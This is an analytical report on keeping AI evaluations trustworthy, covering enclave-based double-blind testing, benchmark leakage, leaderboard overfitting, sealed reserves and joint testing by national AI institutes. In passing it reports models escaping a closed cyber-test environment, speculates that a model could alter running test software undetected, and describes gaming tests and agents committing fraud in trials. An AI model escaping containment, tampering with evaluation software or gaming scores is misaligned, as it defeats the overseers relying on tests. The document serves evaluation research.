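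Three other compromises favoured Google. Its services signed and verified the attestation, although the method is supposed to work without a central verifier. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. Gemini also relies on Google functions that are not in any open library, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list. Removing those functions would have taken too much engineering work, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing this.

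The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google, though less than if they had used an API. With an API, a developer can expose questions through a careless logging setting. In the pilot, Google would probably have had to write code to extract them or tamper with the attestation. The arrangement protects well against accidents but less well against a developer determined to cheat. It is worth having because accidental leaks are probably more common, but Trask and colleagues' phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for this set-up.

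Google could separate the two roles by using another company's cloud, but it would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre. Other developers face a similar difficulty. *AI Security Priorities* lists Microsoft's work with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as the major projects in confidential computing for AI, and in both the cloud provider is the developer's business partner. A public institute with its own protected machines would be more independent, if developers were willing to send their models there.

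Google had to trust the evaluators as well. It could not see what they asked or what Gemini answered, so it could not directly check that they kept to the agreed test.

Even honest operators make mistakes. Miller describes two breaches in 2026 at companies that sell private access to AI models and use enclaves to protect customers' prompts. At Phala, a server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the enclave was switched on, but attackers exploited flawed software inside it. Volunteer reviewers had pointed out part of the weakness in August but missed the steps the attackers used in November. Miller also admits to being one of several reviewers who overlooked a separate flaw in a third company's encryption. An evaluator who approves a developer's code after a brief review could easily miss a similar flaw.

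Evaluators should not rely on attestation to contain models that are good at hacking, since models undergoing a cyber test broke out of a closed environment a month before the pilot. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might help with testing such models, because if a model altered its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the chip takes the fingerprint as the software loads, and they warn that someone who logged in afterwards could change the code. A model that altered running software might also leave the original fingerprint intact.

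### Was it the model that customers use?

Even without seeing the questions, a developer could submit an especially cautious version of its model for testing and sell a different one, because it uploads the weights itself. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test and ran their pollution controls properly only while it lasted. An AI developer would not need detection software, because it already knows when the test is taking place.

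Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, raises the same problem with the safety reports that developers publish. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) points out that no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one people are using, or that the test transcript is complete.

An enclave could help by recording a fingerprint of the weights during the test. Someone would then have to show that customers' answers come from weights with the same fingerprint. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on a cryptographic way to do this. The provider first commits to a particular model, then attaches to each response a proof that the committed model produced it. This method would not keep the questions secret, because the provider still runs the model on them, but combining it with a double-blind test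 would address both problems. Until such a method is in general use, a double-blind score applies only to the weights that the developer chose to upload.

### Bad questions stay bad

A secret question can still be a poor one. MLCommons acknowledged that an early version of its safety test left out several important hazards, and that experts had written artificially clear prompts instead of collecting real ones. It also warned of considerable variance, partly because automatic graders make mistakes. The pilot avoided automatic grading errors by having people at AVERI grade the responses, but an enclave doesn't fix the other problems. It also doesn't prevent a model from exploiting a loophole in a task it has never seen. NIST advises evaluators to close such loopholes and check the transcripts for cheating.

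Double blinding makes some errors harder to find. A developer whose model gets a surprisingly low score would normally go through the answers and might discover that the key is wrong. If it can see neither questions nor answers, it can dispute the score but can't check the key. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks bring their own trust problems. Undetected errors are one such problem, and secrecy from the developer makes it worse.

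Developers can also help evaluators design better tests. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read an outside audit of one of their models and realised they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get most of this benefit from greater access to the model and more information about it. They accept that evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they consider independence more important.

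Rajore and colleagues propose a way to check secret questions without publishing them. An auditor picks 100 at random and reads them to check their quality. If only 95 per cent of the set were good, the chance that all 100 would pass would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The owner first makes a cryptographic commitment to every question, which prevents the owner from swapping in better ones once the auditor has chosen. This is like handing over each question in a locked box, then providing the keys only for the chosen 100. The enclave can later check that the questions in the test match the ones the owner committed to.

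The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a bad question on reading it. Epoch AI's 2024 review of a random sample of FrontierMath problems put the error rate at about one in 20, but Epoch later corrected or removed 42 per cent of the problems in the set. If those were faulty from the start, a random sample of ten would have contained at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time, so the reviewers evidently read faulty problems without seeing what was wrong. Custodians of difficult sets therefore need better reviewers more than larger samples.

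### What is left for a custodian

The enclave protects questions only while a model is answering them. Before and after the pilot, MLCommons had to store its prompts safely, and AVERI's staff handled both prompts and responses. Anyone at either organisation could have copied them. Someone also has to write new questions, keep some in reserve, arrange audits and settle disputes about grading. Double-blind testing also requires checking attestations and code, which few evaluators have the expertise to do well.

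A reliable enclave would narrow a neutral custodian's job and may make developers more willing to accept one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that could see the whole evaluation and vouch for each side to the other, but they expect developers to resist giving up that much control. With an enclave, the intermediary could hold the questions, verify the software and publish the results without seeing the weights.

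Outside evaluations are mostly voluntary, and Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. The double-blind method does not change this, because the enclave will not run a test until the developer has approved it.

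## Do evaluation sets wear out, and can a recalibration schedule correct them?

An evaluation set can lose its value even though its questions don't wear down like platinum. Items may leak into training data. Developers may overfit to the set by adjusting their models in response to the scores, until the models suit it better than they would a fresh one. Models may also become so capable that they answer nearly everything correctly. A custodian can check for leaks and overfitting with a sealed reserve of items that no model has been trained or tested on. A reserve helps little when models outgrow the set, because the reserved questions become too easy just as fast as the ones in use.

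### Items that leak

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaked test questions in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model test questions and let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and the reference answer, and neither was in its input.

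They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong:

| Model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first to last, but the method is harsh because a model could have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. If each model would have failed only a fifth of the leaked items it got right without the leak, ERNIE's corrected average would be about 82 and it would still lead. It would lose first place only if that share were above about 35 per cent. On the other hand, the strict matching rule misses any item that a model saw in paraphrase.

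The hidden part of a test can also leak. Terminal-Bench sets tasks for AI agents and grades the results with checks hidden from them. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers had the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden check enforces, although the task never mentions them. This example is weak on its own, because a music student might guess conventional ranges. But an automatic judge found hidden rules in the model's output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

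*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a clearer estimate of how much a leak raises scores, because its researchers caused the leak themselves. They trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3 per cent on those benchmarks and the clean one 42.5. A copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2, so training on clean data helped more than the leak but took far more data.

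All these figures come from public benchmarks or deliberate leaks, so they indicate how much damage a leak can do but not how often private sets leak.

### Developers who adapt to the scores

A developer can fit a model to a test without having the questions. Trask and colleagues cite a leading laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and then published the top scorer. If all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have made the top scorer look about two standard errors better than it was.

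Developers can also train on problems that resemble the test. The MaxxBench benchmark checks for this by making small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks, such as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder. The replication included no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals, so it could not separate difficulty from overfitting.

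### Models that outgrow the set

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest group of problems in Epoch AI's mathematics test, lasted 14 months. According to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best model scored about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

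The tier now has 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6 per cent is 40 of the 41 private ones. A better model could solve only one more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2 per cent, or 37 problems, and a difference of three problems on a set this small could easily be due to chance. Fable's score also suggests that OpenAI's access to part of the set didn't cause the saturation, because Anthropic had no such access.

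In June 2026, during those 14 months, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, after OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected. These changes account for little of the rise. Even if all 19 problems had been impossible to answer as written, a perfect model could have scored 62 per cent on the old version, and the July 2025 score of 5 per cent would be about 8 per cent on the sound problems alone.

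### How many models can one set test?

Each additional model tested on the same items is another chance for luck to produce a misleading score. Suppose that a custodian tests *k* models on *n* items drawn at random, and that the developers fixed all *k* models before anyone saw a score. A model's true score is the one it would get on an endless supply of similar items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard result that the chance of any score being off by more than ε is at most 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*). Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

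ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the scores of all *k* models lie within ε of their true values. For 300 items and δ = 0.05, ε is 7.8 points for one model, 13.3 for a thousand and 17.1 for a million. Each thousandfold increase in the number of models adds only about four to six points, so a custodian could apparently reuse a set almost indefinitely.

The 13.3-point margin assumes that nobody chose a model in light of earlier scores. Suppose that the 300 items are yes-or-no questions and that a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list scores around 50 per cent, and the luckiest scores about 59, well within 13.3 points of 50. The developer then reverses every list that scored below 50, which raises the average score to about 52.3 per cent. The developer's final entry gives each question the answer that most of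 the lists now give.

That entry scores about 93 per cent. The developer has worked out most of the answer key without reading any of the questions, and would still score 50 per cent on new questions. Blum and Hardt tried a similar attack on leaderboards.

The bound fails because the developer didn't fix the final entry in advance. The entry could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists, depending on which of the random lists scored above 50. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a version of the bound for such cases, which replaces *k* with the number of possible final models. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, this version gives an error of 108 points, so it guarantees nothing.

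### Revealing less

A custodian can prevent this attack by giving less feedback. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, keeps a public best score and changes it only when a new entry beats it by a set margin. If the margin is 2 points and the best score is 70, an entry that scores 71 gets the reply "70", and one that scores 74.3 gets "74". The developer with the random lists would learn almost nothing, because hardly any list would beat the previous best by the margin.

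With a 2-point margin, the best score can improve only about 50 times between 0 and 100, however many entries arrive, so the developer's choices can depend on the answer key only through a short record. Blum and Hardt prove that with *k* entries and *n* test items, the published best score stays within an error of order (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3) of the true best, even if developers adapt to every reply. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow as √*k*. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best model so far, and halving its error takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for models fixed in advance.

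*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which suits researchers who have their own training data. A researcher submits a result, and an algorithm checks whether the result on the training data is close to the result on the hidden data. If it is, the researcher receives only a confirmation. If not, the algorithm returns the result on the hidden data with random noise added. Dwork and colleagues show that a hidden set of *n* items can support a number of queries exponential in *n*, provided the researcher overfits at most on the order of *n*² times.

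Guarantees like these need large sets. Bertran and colleagues analyse a stricter Ladder that reports only "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, their formula bounds the error in the first best score at 2.4 points and in the seventh at 4.7. With 300 items, the bounds are 9.7 and 19.2 points.

The number of items needed also depends on how many accounts a participant controls and what the leaderboard shows. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, which users can weight as they like. An entry can then be "best" in many ways, so developers get useful feedback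 far more often. With *k* entries and a fixed number of criteria, the necessary number of items grows as log *k*, but it grows as √*k* if the number of criteria itself grows like log *k*. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 doubles log *k* and multiplies √*k* by ten.

They tested this on snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. The leaderboard showed task scores only for entries that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task. In nearly all trials, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones. When the leaderboard showed only new records in a single overall score, this happened in about half of the trials.

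AI custodians also have to decide how many scores to publish. NIST posts the score of every submitted system so that developers can't hide bad ones, while the Ladder withholds most scores to protect the set. A custodian could keep some of both benefits by publishing the number of submissions from each developer and a rounded best score.

### What ordinary researchers do

In practice, researchers have overfitted much less than an attacker could. After researchers had reused the image sets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, a team built new test sets by following the original collection procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, largely because the new images differed slightly from the old ones. Allouah and Duchi note that the models' relative progress mostly carried over. If years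 of tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost much of their advantage on the new images.

The contest platform Kaggle provides another check because it shows entrants their scores on one part of the hidden data during a contest and uses another part for the final ranking. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than 100 contests that found little evidence of severe overfitting.

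One explanation is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements and ignore small ones, as if they were using the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues propose another: successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had an AI agent develop models on eight datasets using validation scores (scores on data set aside for comparing versions). They then compressed its strategy into at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave that to a fresh agent that had no access to the scores. The fresh agent largely matched the original's performance. A message that short can't carry much information about the quirks of particular test items.

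They also ran a version in which the agent could read the validation data and was told to maximise its score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, its validation result was more than 10 per cent better than its result on data it hadn't seen, and fresh agents could not reproduce those gains. This gives a custodian a reason to guard the items more strictly than the scores.

Later work on language models only partly supports this. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, once with the original wording and once with paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with public and private halves, models' estimated abilities on the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97.

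These results are reassuring about rankings, but GIM was new, and Xiao and Cheng's models are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which is older than the base models with very unequal leaks. Xiao and Cheng's simulation suggests that rankings start to change noticeably once a leak favours some models by about 16 points. A stronger test would repeat the ImageNet exercise on a heavily used private set, with new items written to the same specification.

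### A worked recalibration

Suppose that a custodian has a used set and a sealed reserve, each with 500 items. A new model takes both, and so do some older reference models, whose weights the custodian has kept frozen:

| | Used set | Sealed reserve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Older reference models (average) | 60% | 57% | 3 points |

The new model scores eight points lower on the reserve than on the used set. The reference models came out before the used set was written, so they can't have trained on it. They also score three points lower on the reserve, because it is harder. The other five points of the new model's drop may be due to leakage or overfitting.

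Those five points depend on four scores, each with its own sampling error. If the scores are independent, and the reference average is no more precise than a single model's score, the standard error is

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 500) ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 points. The result is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so the test is inconclusive. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to +13 points, which includes both no leak and a serious one.

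Each set would need about 1,350 items for five points to equal two standard errors. Even then, a real five-point leak would exceed that threshold only about half the time. Xiao and Cheng use 2.8 standard errors as their minimum detectable effect, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detection. By that standard, the custodian needs about 2,650 items per set, while FrontierMath has 338 problems.

Treating the scores as independent probably overstates the error. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so if the used set contains many easy items, the new model and the reference models all score higher, and part of the error cancels out. With a correlation of 0.3 between their answers, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points, and the number of items needed to meet the two-standard-error requirement would fall to about 950.

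Subtracting the reference models' three points also assumes that a harder set costs every model the same number of points. A strong model usually loses fewer, because it has less room to improve on the easier set. Xiao and Cheng use the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives the chance of a correct answer as a logistic function of the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Applied to the average scores, that curve converts the reference models' drop from 60 to 57 into a drop of 2.4 points for the new model, which leaves 5.6 points unexplained.

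The custodian could still publish a corrected score by adding the three points of difficulty back to the reserve score, which gives 75 per cent. But this has a standard error of 3.7 points, about twice that of the original 80 per cent. The Bureau's correction was clearly worthwhile because the 35 µg error in its mass unit was far larger than the uncertainty of the correction. Here the custodian would do better to publish all four scores.

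### Choosing the reference models

Without reference models, a custodian can easily mistake a score drop caused by harder paraphrases for a sign of leakage. Xiao and Cheng found that on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, models that had not trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Deliberately contaminated models in results that Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev released in 2024 showed gaps of the same size. Scores fell because paraphrasing had made the wrong endings harder to rule out.

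Clean reference models are scarce. In one collection of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, Xiao and Cheng found that nine of the benchmarks had no model old enough to be certainly clean. Very old models are not much use, because a model that solves almost nothing on either of two sets can't be used to tell which is harder. Even the best models at FrontierMath's launch solved almost none of it. The custodian needs models that are too old to have seen the items but good enough to solve perhaps a third to two thirds of them. It also needs to store their weights, because a company may withdraw or change a model that it offers only through an API.

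The reserve items also have to be newly written. Some of the deliberately contaminated models had trained on paraphrases of the test items, and comparing their scores on the originals and the paraphrases did not reveal the contamination at all. Xiao and Cheng detected it by comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on new items of the same kind, where these models scored about 33 points lower.

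### Graded use for test sets

The BIPM's graded scheme, in which less-used cylinders check the ones in regular use, suggests a similar arrangement for questions:

| Tier | Which models meet the items | What happens to the items afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Any, since the items are public | They stay public |
| Current use | Every model submitted for testing | The custodian publishes them once a check fails or scores approach the top |
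| Limited use | The reference models and a few leading ones, once a year | They replace the current-use set when it retires |
| Sealed reserve | The reference models and one leading model, only if the tiers above disagree | They move to limited use |

Unlike the cylinders, the items can only move up this table, towards wider use. The custodian must keep writing new ones for the reserve.

The Bureau's intervals are too long for AI. It uses its best working standards once every five years, but Tier 4 of FrontierMath went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months, so a reserve opened on that schedule would probably be too easy on its first use. A fixed date is also a poor trigger for a check, because the chance of leaks and overfitting depends on how many models have been tested on the items and how many scores their developers have received. The custodian could limit both numbers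 and check the set when either limit is reached, or after a year at the latest.

A custodian also should not copy the CCM's practice of limiting each change in the agreed kilogram to 5 µg. A leak can add ten points to one model's score at once, and correcting the score gradually would leave that model with an unfair advantage in the meantime.

### No way to wash an item

When the Bureau's working standards gathered dirt, it could wash some of them and measure the rest against the clean ones. A custodian can't restore a leaked question this way, because it can't remove the question from models that have already trained on it. Rewording the question may change its difficulty, as with HellaSwag. Angulo and colleagues also point out that training on reworded items can still raise a model's score on the originals.

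*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not train on. When a language model reads a question, it computes a large set of internal numbers and writes its answer from them. Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish these numbers and the correct answer without the text, and translate the numbers for models with a different design. The idea is at an early stage, and one obvious weakness is that a model that can answer a question from these numbers can probably also repeat the question, so a developer could then train on the text.

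Testing a model on the reserve also uses it up, at least if the model runs on its developer's servers. Epoch's 20 withheld Tier 4 problems are an example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of them and three of the 28 that OpenAI could read. That 14-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so the comparison settled little. Epoch has since tested GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same 20 problems, and each run through OpenAI's systems was another chance for a leak. Double-blind testing would make a reserve last longer, but developers would still learn something from every score.

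The thing being measured can change too. After finding a mistake in the wording of a Tier 4 problem, Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10 per cent and adjusted their scores (Epoch AI). This resembles the Bureau's updating of old certificates, and it works as long as the old models are still available. Changes in the test set-up can matter far more. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC Prize's grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 per cent for the same model on the semi-private set, using ARC Prize's standard software. A reference model can link two sets only if the custodian runs it with the same software and budget each time.

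### Standards that laboratories use up

The kilogram is an unusual standard because its keepers tried to preserve one object. The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps standards that laboratories are supposed to use up. Vaccines, hormones and clotting factors vary in strength in ways that weighing can't detect, so manufacturers compare each batch with a WHO reference material, kept as a large stock of identical sealed ampoules. Each ampoule has an assigned number of International Units, and laboratories open them to calibrate their own tests.

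Before the old material runs out, several laboratories test a candidate replacement alongside it. If an old ampoule contains 100 units and the new ones prove 1.08 times as potent, WHO assigns 108 units to each new ampoule. This keeps the unit the same when the material changes. A custodian of AI tests could do much the same by running reference models on the old and new sets before retiring the old one. Just as all the ampoules are filled from one vat, the custodian could also commission a large pool of questions at once and divide them at random into single-use packs. The packs would differ in difficulty only by chance, but the unopened ones would all become too easy at the same time.

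Unlike an ampoule, a frozen model can be reused without being used up. The same model can be tested on the first set and the fifth, so the custodian can compare the two sets directly instead of combining four separate comparisons. In the worked example, the reference models' three-point difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the custodian had to change reference models at each of four replacements, and the errors were independent, the standard error over the whole chain would be about 6.2 points. The custodian will still have to change reference models sometimes, because a model that scored in the middle of the range on the first set may solve almost nothing on the fifth.

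Examination boards face a similar problem every year. They write a new paper to keep the questions secret, but they want a grade to mean the same thing from year to year. One solution, called equating, is to include some questions, known as anchor items, in both papers. Suppose last year's candidates averaged 50 per cent on the anchor items and 60 on the whole paper, while this year's averaged 55 and 58. This year's candidates appear to be about five points stronger, so they would have averaged about 65 on last year's paper. The new paper is therefore about seven points harder, and the board adjusts the grades to match.

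Anchor items have to stay secret between examinations. If they leaked, this year's candidates would look stronger than they were, the paper would look harder than it was, and the board would raise everyone's grade. AI custodians can avoid this by using common examinees instead of common questions, giving the same frozen models both tests. With pupils, sitting the first paper would affect their performance on the second, but taking one test doesn't change a frozen model.

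Equating and the WHO's method both require the old and new standards to measure the same thing, a condition FrontierMath's successors don't meet. The Tier 4 problems require an answer that a program can check, while *FrontierMath Erdős* requires a complete, formally verified proof of an unsolved problem. QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 and solved 2 of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Running older models on both sets would not show how to convert one score into the other.

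## What would national institutes compare with one another?

A custodian can check its used questions against a sealed reserve on its own, but a fault in how it runs its tests would affect the results from both sets. Metrology institutes find such faults by comparing results with one another, and each has a kilogram to compare. AI institutes could compare copies of a shared secret test set, sets they have each written, or their procedures for testing models.

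### A copy of the secret questions

If ten institutes hold copies of one secret test set, and each has a 3 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent a year. A single leak ruins all ten copies because they contain the same questions. Copies of the kilogram did not share this risk. If NIST had dropped K20, the United States would have needed a new national prototype, but every other cylinder would have kept its mass.

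Comparing the institutes' copies of an evaluation set would be pointless, because copies of a file, unlike platinum cylinders, stay identical unless someone edits one. The models' familiarity with the questions does change, but it doesn't depend on which copy an institute uses.

Some institutes would probably refuse to hand over their most sensitive questions anyway. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about how evaluators test models. But it makes an exception for details such as datasets on cyberattacks or chemical and biological hazards, which could help attackers or contaminate later tests, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

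### Sets that each institute writes itself

If each institute wrote its own questions to a common specification, a leak would spoil only one set, but the institutes' scores would then differ partly because their questions did. In 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea each wrote six scenarios to test whether AI agents leak private information while doing office tasks with tools such as email and databases. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for three unnamed models. In Singapore's set-up, Model B completed 58 per cent of its runs on the Singaporean scenarios without a mistake, and 36 per cent on the Korean ones. Model A's figures were 17 and 21 per cent, so no single correction for difficulty would fit both models.

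Separate sets can still help expose leaks, since a model that does well on one institute's set and badly on all the others may have seen that set. But they are a poor way to find out whether an institute runs its tests properly.

### The testing procedure

Since 2019, the kilogram comparisons have compared procedures, because the weights each institute sends to Sèvres only convey the results of its own experiments.

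AI institutes could do this more easily because they can copy a model's weights exactly. They can all test the same model at the same time, and nothing changes in transit. Each institute would run the model on the same questions with its own software. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the institutes could look for the cause in their prompts, tools, grading or sampling settings (which control how random the answers are). They would need a model with public weights, or a frozen copy from the developer.

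The questions for such a comparison don't have to be secret. If the model has seen some of them in training, every institute's score rises by about the same amount, and the increase cancels when the institutes subtract one score from another. They can therefore use public or retired questions and leave the secret ones with a single custodian, as in NIST's testbed. They should still avoid badly leaked sets, because a model that recites an answer from memory will probably do so whatever the prompt, which would hide the differences the institutes are looking for.

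### What the joint exercises have compared

Government AI institutes have tested models together since November 2024, when they founded what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their first exercise was a small trial of their methods on Llama-3.1 405B, a public model from Meta. A second covered conversations in several languages. The third, on agents, was published in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission took part.

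Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe its two strands. In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public models, labelled E and F, on hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. The models made ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles from a set called InterCode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The institutes agreed on standard settings and then varied them one at a time:

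| Change | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average on InterCode fell by about 39 per cent; Model F's scores hardly changed |
| Adding instructions to reason step by step, in two versions | On InterCode, Model E fell from 67.5 per cent to 62.0 and 62.8, and Model F from 56.5 to 55.6 and 50.8 |
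| Removing one of the two main programming tools | Slight falls, because the models usually found a way round |
| Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process | Almost none |

In the overall statistical analysis, only the temperature effect on Model E was clearly distinguishable from chance. Model F was probably less sensitive to temperature because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. The list of key findings at the end of the cybersecurity strand swaps the two models by mistake.

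The last row shows why it is risky to guess at causes. Model E solved hardly any more Cybench puzzles when its text limit was doubled, even though it had hit the original limit in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts.

Some failures came from the test setup. On one InterCode puzzle, both models failed all ten attempts because the test machine couldn't find the web address of a file that opened in an ordinary browser. In another puzzle, the instructions gave a file the wrong name, which caused four failures in ten. An institute with a working internet connection or a corrected prompt could have reported a higher score for the same model.

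The three institutes divided the variations among themselves and pooled the results, so the exercise was like drawing up an uncertainty budget. It showed which settings an institute has to specify, but not how much the institutes' own scores would have differed.

### Disagreements about grading

The other strand tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran all the main tests, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Staff at the institutes graded the results in the languages they knew. Two AI models also graded every run. Depending on the language, the larger one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the smaller one on 23 to 41 per cent.

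The AI graders were usually more lenient than people. They classified one task, moving money from stolen accounts, as harmless. People tended to fail an agent for starting a harmful task even if it then stopped to ask a question, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished.

If an AI grader disagrees with human graders on 20 per cent of tasks and is more lenient in three quarters of those, its pass rate will be ten percentage points too high. Two institutes with different AI graders could easily differ by that much. Human graders also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

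The Singapore–Korea test reduced this problem by replacing broad judgements with factual yes-or-no criteria. For example, the grader had to decide whether an email disclosed an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. When staff checked a sample, they agreed with the AI grader on 99.3 per cent of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6 per cent in Korea's. These figures are for single criteria, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for whole tasks, but the method is promising.

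### Singapore and Korea test the same models

The Singapore–Korea test is the closest that AI institutes have come to a key comparison. Both institutes ran the same three models ten times on each of the twelve scenarios, and used the same AI grader and criteria. Each built its own testing software. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything it was asked and handled all the data safely:

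| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 1.7 |
| Singaporean | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 23.3 |
| Singaporean | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | −3.3 |
| Korean | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 1.4 |
| Korean | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 4.7 |
| Korean | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 0.9 |

Five of the six pairs agree to within five points. The exception is Model B on the Singaporean scenarios, where the gap is about 2.6 standard errors and so probably real. The gap is in task completion. Model B completed the whole task in only 35 of Singapore's runs and 21 of Korea's, although it handled data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's.

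The all-or-nothing score makes this gap look larger. Model B met 91 per cent of the individual task-completion criteria in Singapore and 86 per cent in Korea. A few more missed criteria, spread over many runs, turned a difference of less than six points into a 23-point difference in the all-or-nothing score.

Baek and colleagues did not separate the causes, but their counts rule some out. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. On the Korean scenarios, 17 of Singapore's 180 runs hit the limit and none of Korea's did. Singapore left those 17 runs out of its percentages. Counting them as failures would change Singapore's figures for Models A, B and C to 20.0, 33.3 and 16.7 per cent, all within two points of Korea's. Leaving them out therefore explains most of the small disagreement on those scenarios.

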